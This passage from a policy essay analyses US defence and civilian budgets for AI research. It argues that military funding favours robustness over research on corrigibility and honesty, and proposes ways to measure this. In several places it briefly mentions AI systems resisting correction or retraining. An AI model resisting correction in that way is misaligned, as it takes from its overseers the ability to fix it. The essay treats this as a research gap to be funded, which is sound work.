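All but $1 billion of the group's request is "mandatory" money, which the Pentagon wants Congress to provide outside the annual appropriations. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the $350 billion package that includes this money. Rob Wittman, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, called the push for that package "challenging", according to Defense Daily. If Congress rejects the package but approves the other $1 billion, the group's budget would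 still more than quadruple.

DARPA's 2027 request of $5.04 billion is 17 per cent more than the $4.32 billion it gives as its 2026 budget. The rise is only 5 per cent if the 2026 total includes the $467 million DARPA also got that year from the separate budget act.

The Pentagon asked for $112 million for the account of its independent operational test office, down from $336 million. (Senator Warren's letter put the cut at almost 80 per cent, presumably from a different baseline.) Over the same year, two budget lines for test technology and facilities would double, from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The Pentagon evidently still wants to test its weapons, but to spend much less on independent judgement of the results. The names of the two growing lines don't indicate whether they would pay for tests of honesty or corrigibility.

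Congress makes the final decision on these budgets. In summer 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had passed neither the 2027 defence authorisation act, which sets policy and spending limits, nor the appropriations act, which provides the money. The House Appropriations Committee had proposed $3.2 billion less in discretionary funding for selected weapon systems than the Pentagon wanted. As of early December, no final authorisation act appears to be public.

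The safeguards in the Senate committee's draft of that act are requirements rather than funding. But the draft's register of failures and near misses could affect later spending by giving officials some evidence of how often AI systems resist correction.

### Autonomy dollars per research dollar

A direct test of the claim about skewed funding would be to divide the money for robustness by the money for corrigibility and honesty. This ratio can't be calculated from the published budget lines. None of them is labelled as corrigibility or honesty research, but that doesn't show that no money was spent on it.

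A cruder ratio compares the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI in 2026 with spending on AI research that might count as safety work. The result depends on how broadly one defines safety work.

| What counts as safety research | Sum requested | Autonomy and AI dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All Pentagon AI research | $582 million | 23 |
| All DARPA AI research | $242 million | 55 |
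| A tenth of DARPA AI research | $24 million | 554 |

The figures in the first two rows are surely too high, because much of that research has nothing to do with safety. The one-tenth share in the last row is a guess. Some of the research money may also be included in the $13.4 billion. The safety figures would be higher if any of the AI research filed under robotics counted as safety research.

Even if the Pentagon spent 554 times as much on drones as on research, that would not prove it neglects research. Drones are expensive, research is fairly cheap, and one good method for catching false reports could serve every drone in the force. The ratio doesn't show whether another million dollars would do more good in research than in drones, which is what the Pentagon should care about.

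The ratio can also change when spending on safety research does not. Suppose DARPA's AI research stays at $242 million in 2027. The Autonomous Warfare Group's budget would be 226 times that if Congress granted the full request, but only about four times that if Congress granted the $1 billion in regular funding alone.

If the Pentagon set aside a fixed share of the group's budget for research on control and honesty, funding for that research would rise and fall with the budget. A 1 per cent share would come to $546 million under the full request, more than twice DARPA's 2026 request for all AI research. Under the smaller budget it would be $10 million, about what GARD cost in a year.

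### Who else pays

AI companies probably pay for most research on corrigibility and honesty, because they train the models and would lose customers if they couldn't correct those models. But the leading companies don't publish their spending by safety property. As an illustration, a company that employed a hundred researchers on these problems at $1 million each per year, including computing, would spend $100 million a year.

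Companies have a milder version of the military's bias. They have a strong reason to reduce invented facts because their customers complain about them. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model would resist retraining in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. A military that leaves corrigibility to companies is therefore relying on customers who, like the military, mostly pay to fix faults they can see.

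Philanthropists don't have to satisfy customers or counter enemies, so they can pay for research on problems that are years away. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The weakness of this funding is that a few donors' opinions decide what gets studied.

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with about £15 million ($20 million) for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The project's backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The institute is a government body with "security" in its name, so its funding of this work shows that a concern with national security can lead to support for alignment research as well as robustness.

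Among American civilian agencies, NSF requested $412 million for all kinds of AI research in 2026, and NIST requested $47.8 million. The published totals do not list safety research separately, so it is about as hard to tell which safety properties are funded by civilian money as by military money.

The dedicated funds are small. One DARPA programme at $10 million a year would equal half of the Alignment Project's initial funding. A single research manager at DARPA could therefore greatly help or harm the study of corrigibility with a very small share of defence spending.

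### Three possible effects of defence money

Suppose DARPA spends $10 million a year on robustness research, which pays for 40 researchers at $250,000 each. The table gives three hypothetical scenarios for what those researchers would have done without the funding.

| Effect | Without the money, the 40 would have worked on | Robustness gains | Corrigibility loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | robustness (10), corrigibility (20), something else (10) | 30 researchers | 20 researchers |
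| Filling a gap | something else (40) | 40 researchers | none |
| Adding to one side | robustness (25), something else (15) | 15 researchers | none |

All three would look identical in DARPA's accounts.

Federal budgets show no sign of crowding out. The Pentagon's share of the government's AI research was 30 per cent in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2025, and it stayed at 32 per cent in the 2026 request, in which military and civilian research both fell. If the Pentagon were displacing civilian funders, its share should have risen. (These are partly requests, and Congress may have changed the balance.)

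A rising defence budget could draw people away from safety research even if civilian grants held steady, because researchers can be scarcer than money. But most of the engineers attracted by an extra $54 billion for drones would probably come from other engineering jobs, since few people who can build a drone's guidance system would otherwise have studied corrigibility.

The argument that defence money fills a gap is strongest for SABER, because no hospital or bank would pay a team to attack a military vehicle with jammers and misleading sensor data. AI Forge may also fill a gap, if DARPA is right that industry underexplores the programme's subjects. But an agency launching a programme has an incentive to call its subject neglected, and AI companies already study interpretability and control.

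AI Forge could displace some civilian research. NSF is a partner in the programme, and its budget request for AI research fell by a quarter in 2026. If NSF paid its share from that budget, it would have less for other subjects. The change might still favour the neglected properties, since most of AI Forge's challenges concern interpretability and control. The effect depends on which grants NSF would give up, which it hasn't published.

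GARD seems to have added to robustness research more than it diverted effort from other safety work, since part of its work would have gone ahead anyway. There is no evidence that it drew researchers away from corrigibility.

Funding robustness research can do harm even if it takes nothing away from corrigibility research. If engineers keep improving drones' resistance to jamming while research on correcting drones makes no progress, each improvement gives a drone with a bad objective more time to act on it.

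### Data that could separate them

Because GARD ended in 2024, it would be easy to test how its funding affected research by following its researchers' later publications and funding acknowledgements. If most kept working on adversarial inputs with other money, DARPA had probably been paying for work that others would have supported. If many turned to corrigibility or honesty, the programme may have been keeping them from working on those properties. If they left AI safety altogether, DARPA had probably been funding safety work that others would not.

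The comparison would need a second group of robustness researchers who never had GARD money. People from every part of machine learning were moving to language models in those years, and without a second group, that shift would look like an effect of the programme's ending.

A stronger test would compare teams that narrowly won a DARPA contract with teams that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in skill and interests, so later differences in what they studied would mostly come from the funding. The losing teams could still be studied because AI researchers, unlike Cold War physicists, have enough other sponsors to keep working. DARPA knows which proposals came close, but it doesn't normally publish the losing ones.

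Neither test would show how much money goes to each property. The Pentagon could track this by requiring managers to tag each component in the justification books with the properties it studies. Tags for the four properties in NSPM-11 would also show whether agencies were following its research priorities. Corrigibility and honesty would need their own tags. Managers would be tempted to claim fashionable properties, as they may have done with AI keywords in 2020, so auditors would have to check a sample of the tags.

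Companies would also have to disclose some of their spending. Even a broad range, such as $10 million to $50 million a year on honesty, would show whether military funding was large or small by comparison.

### Classified spending

These figures leave out classified research. Forecast International reports that DARPA requested $974 million for one classified project in 2026. That is 56 per cent of the $1,733.5 million budget element that contains it, and about a fifth of DARPA's whole budget for the year. If DARPA spent a fortieth of that money on corrigibility, the amount would roughly match the $24 million in the last row of the ratio table. No public information suggests that it does, though the possibility can't be ruled out.

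The project is a small part of the classified research budget. For 2027, the Department of War requested $9 billion for classified programmes in its defence-wide research account and another $17.3 billion in the Space Force's. Most of that money is probably for satellites, intelligence systems and weapons, but a fraction of 1 per cent would substantially change the total funding for a neglected safety property.

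Secret spending could shift the result in either direction. The Pentagon has good reason to hide research on how an enemy could defeat its weapons, and less reason to hide a general method for making models accept correction. Secret spending may therefore lean towards robustness, so the public figures would make military spending look more balanced than it is. But the Pentagon runs commercial models on classified networks, and research on controlling those models may be secret as well.

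Members of Congress on the defence committees can see classified budgets. They could order a count of the safety research on each property, across open and secret programmes, and publish only the totals. An enemy would learn very little from these about any particular weapon.
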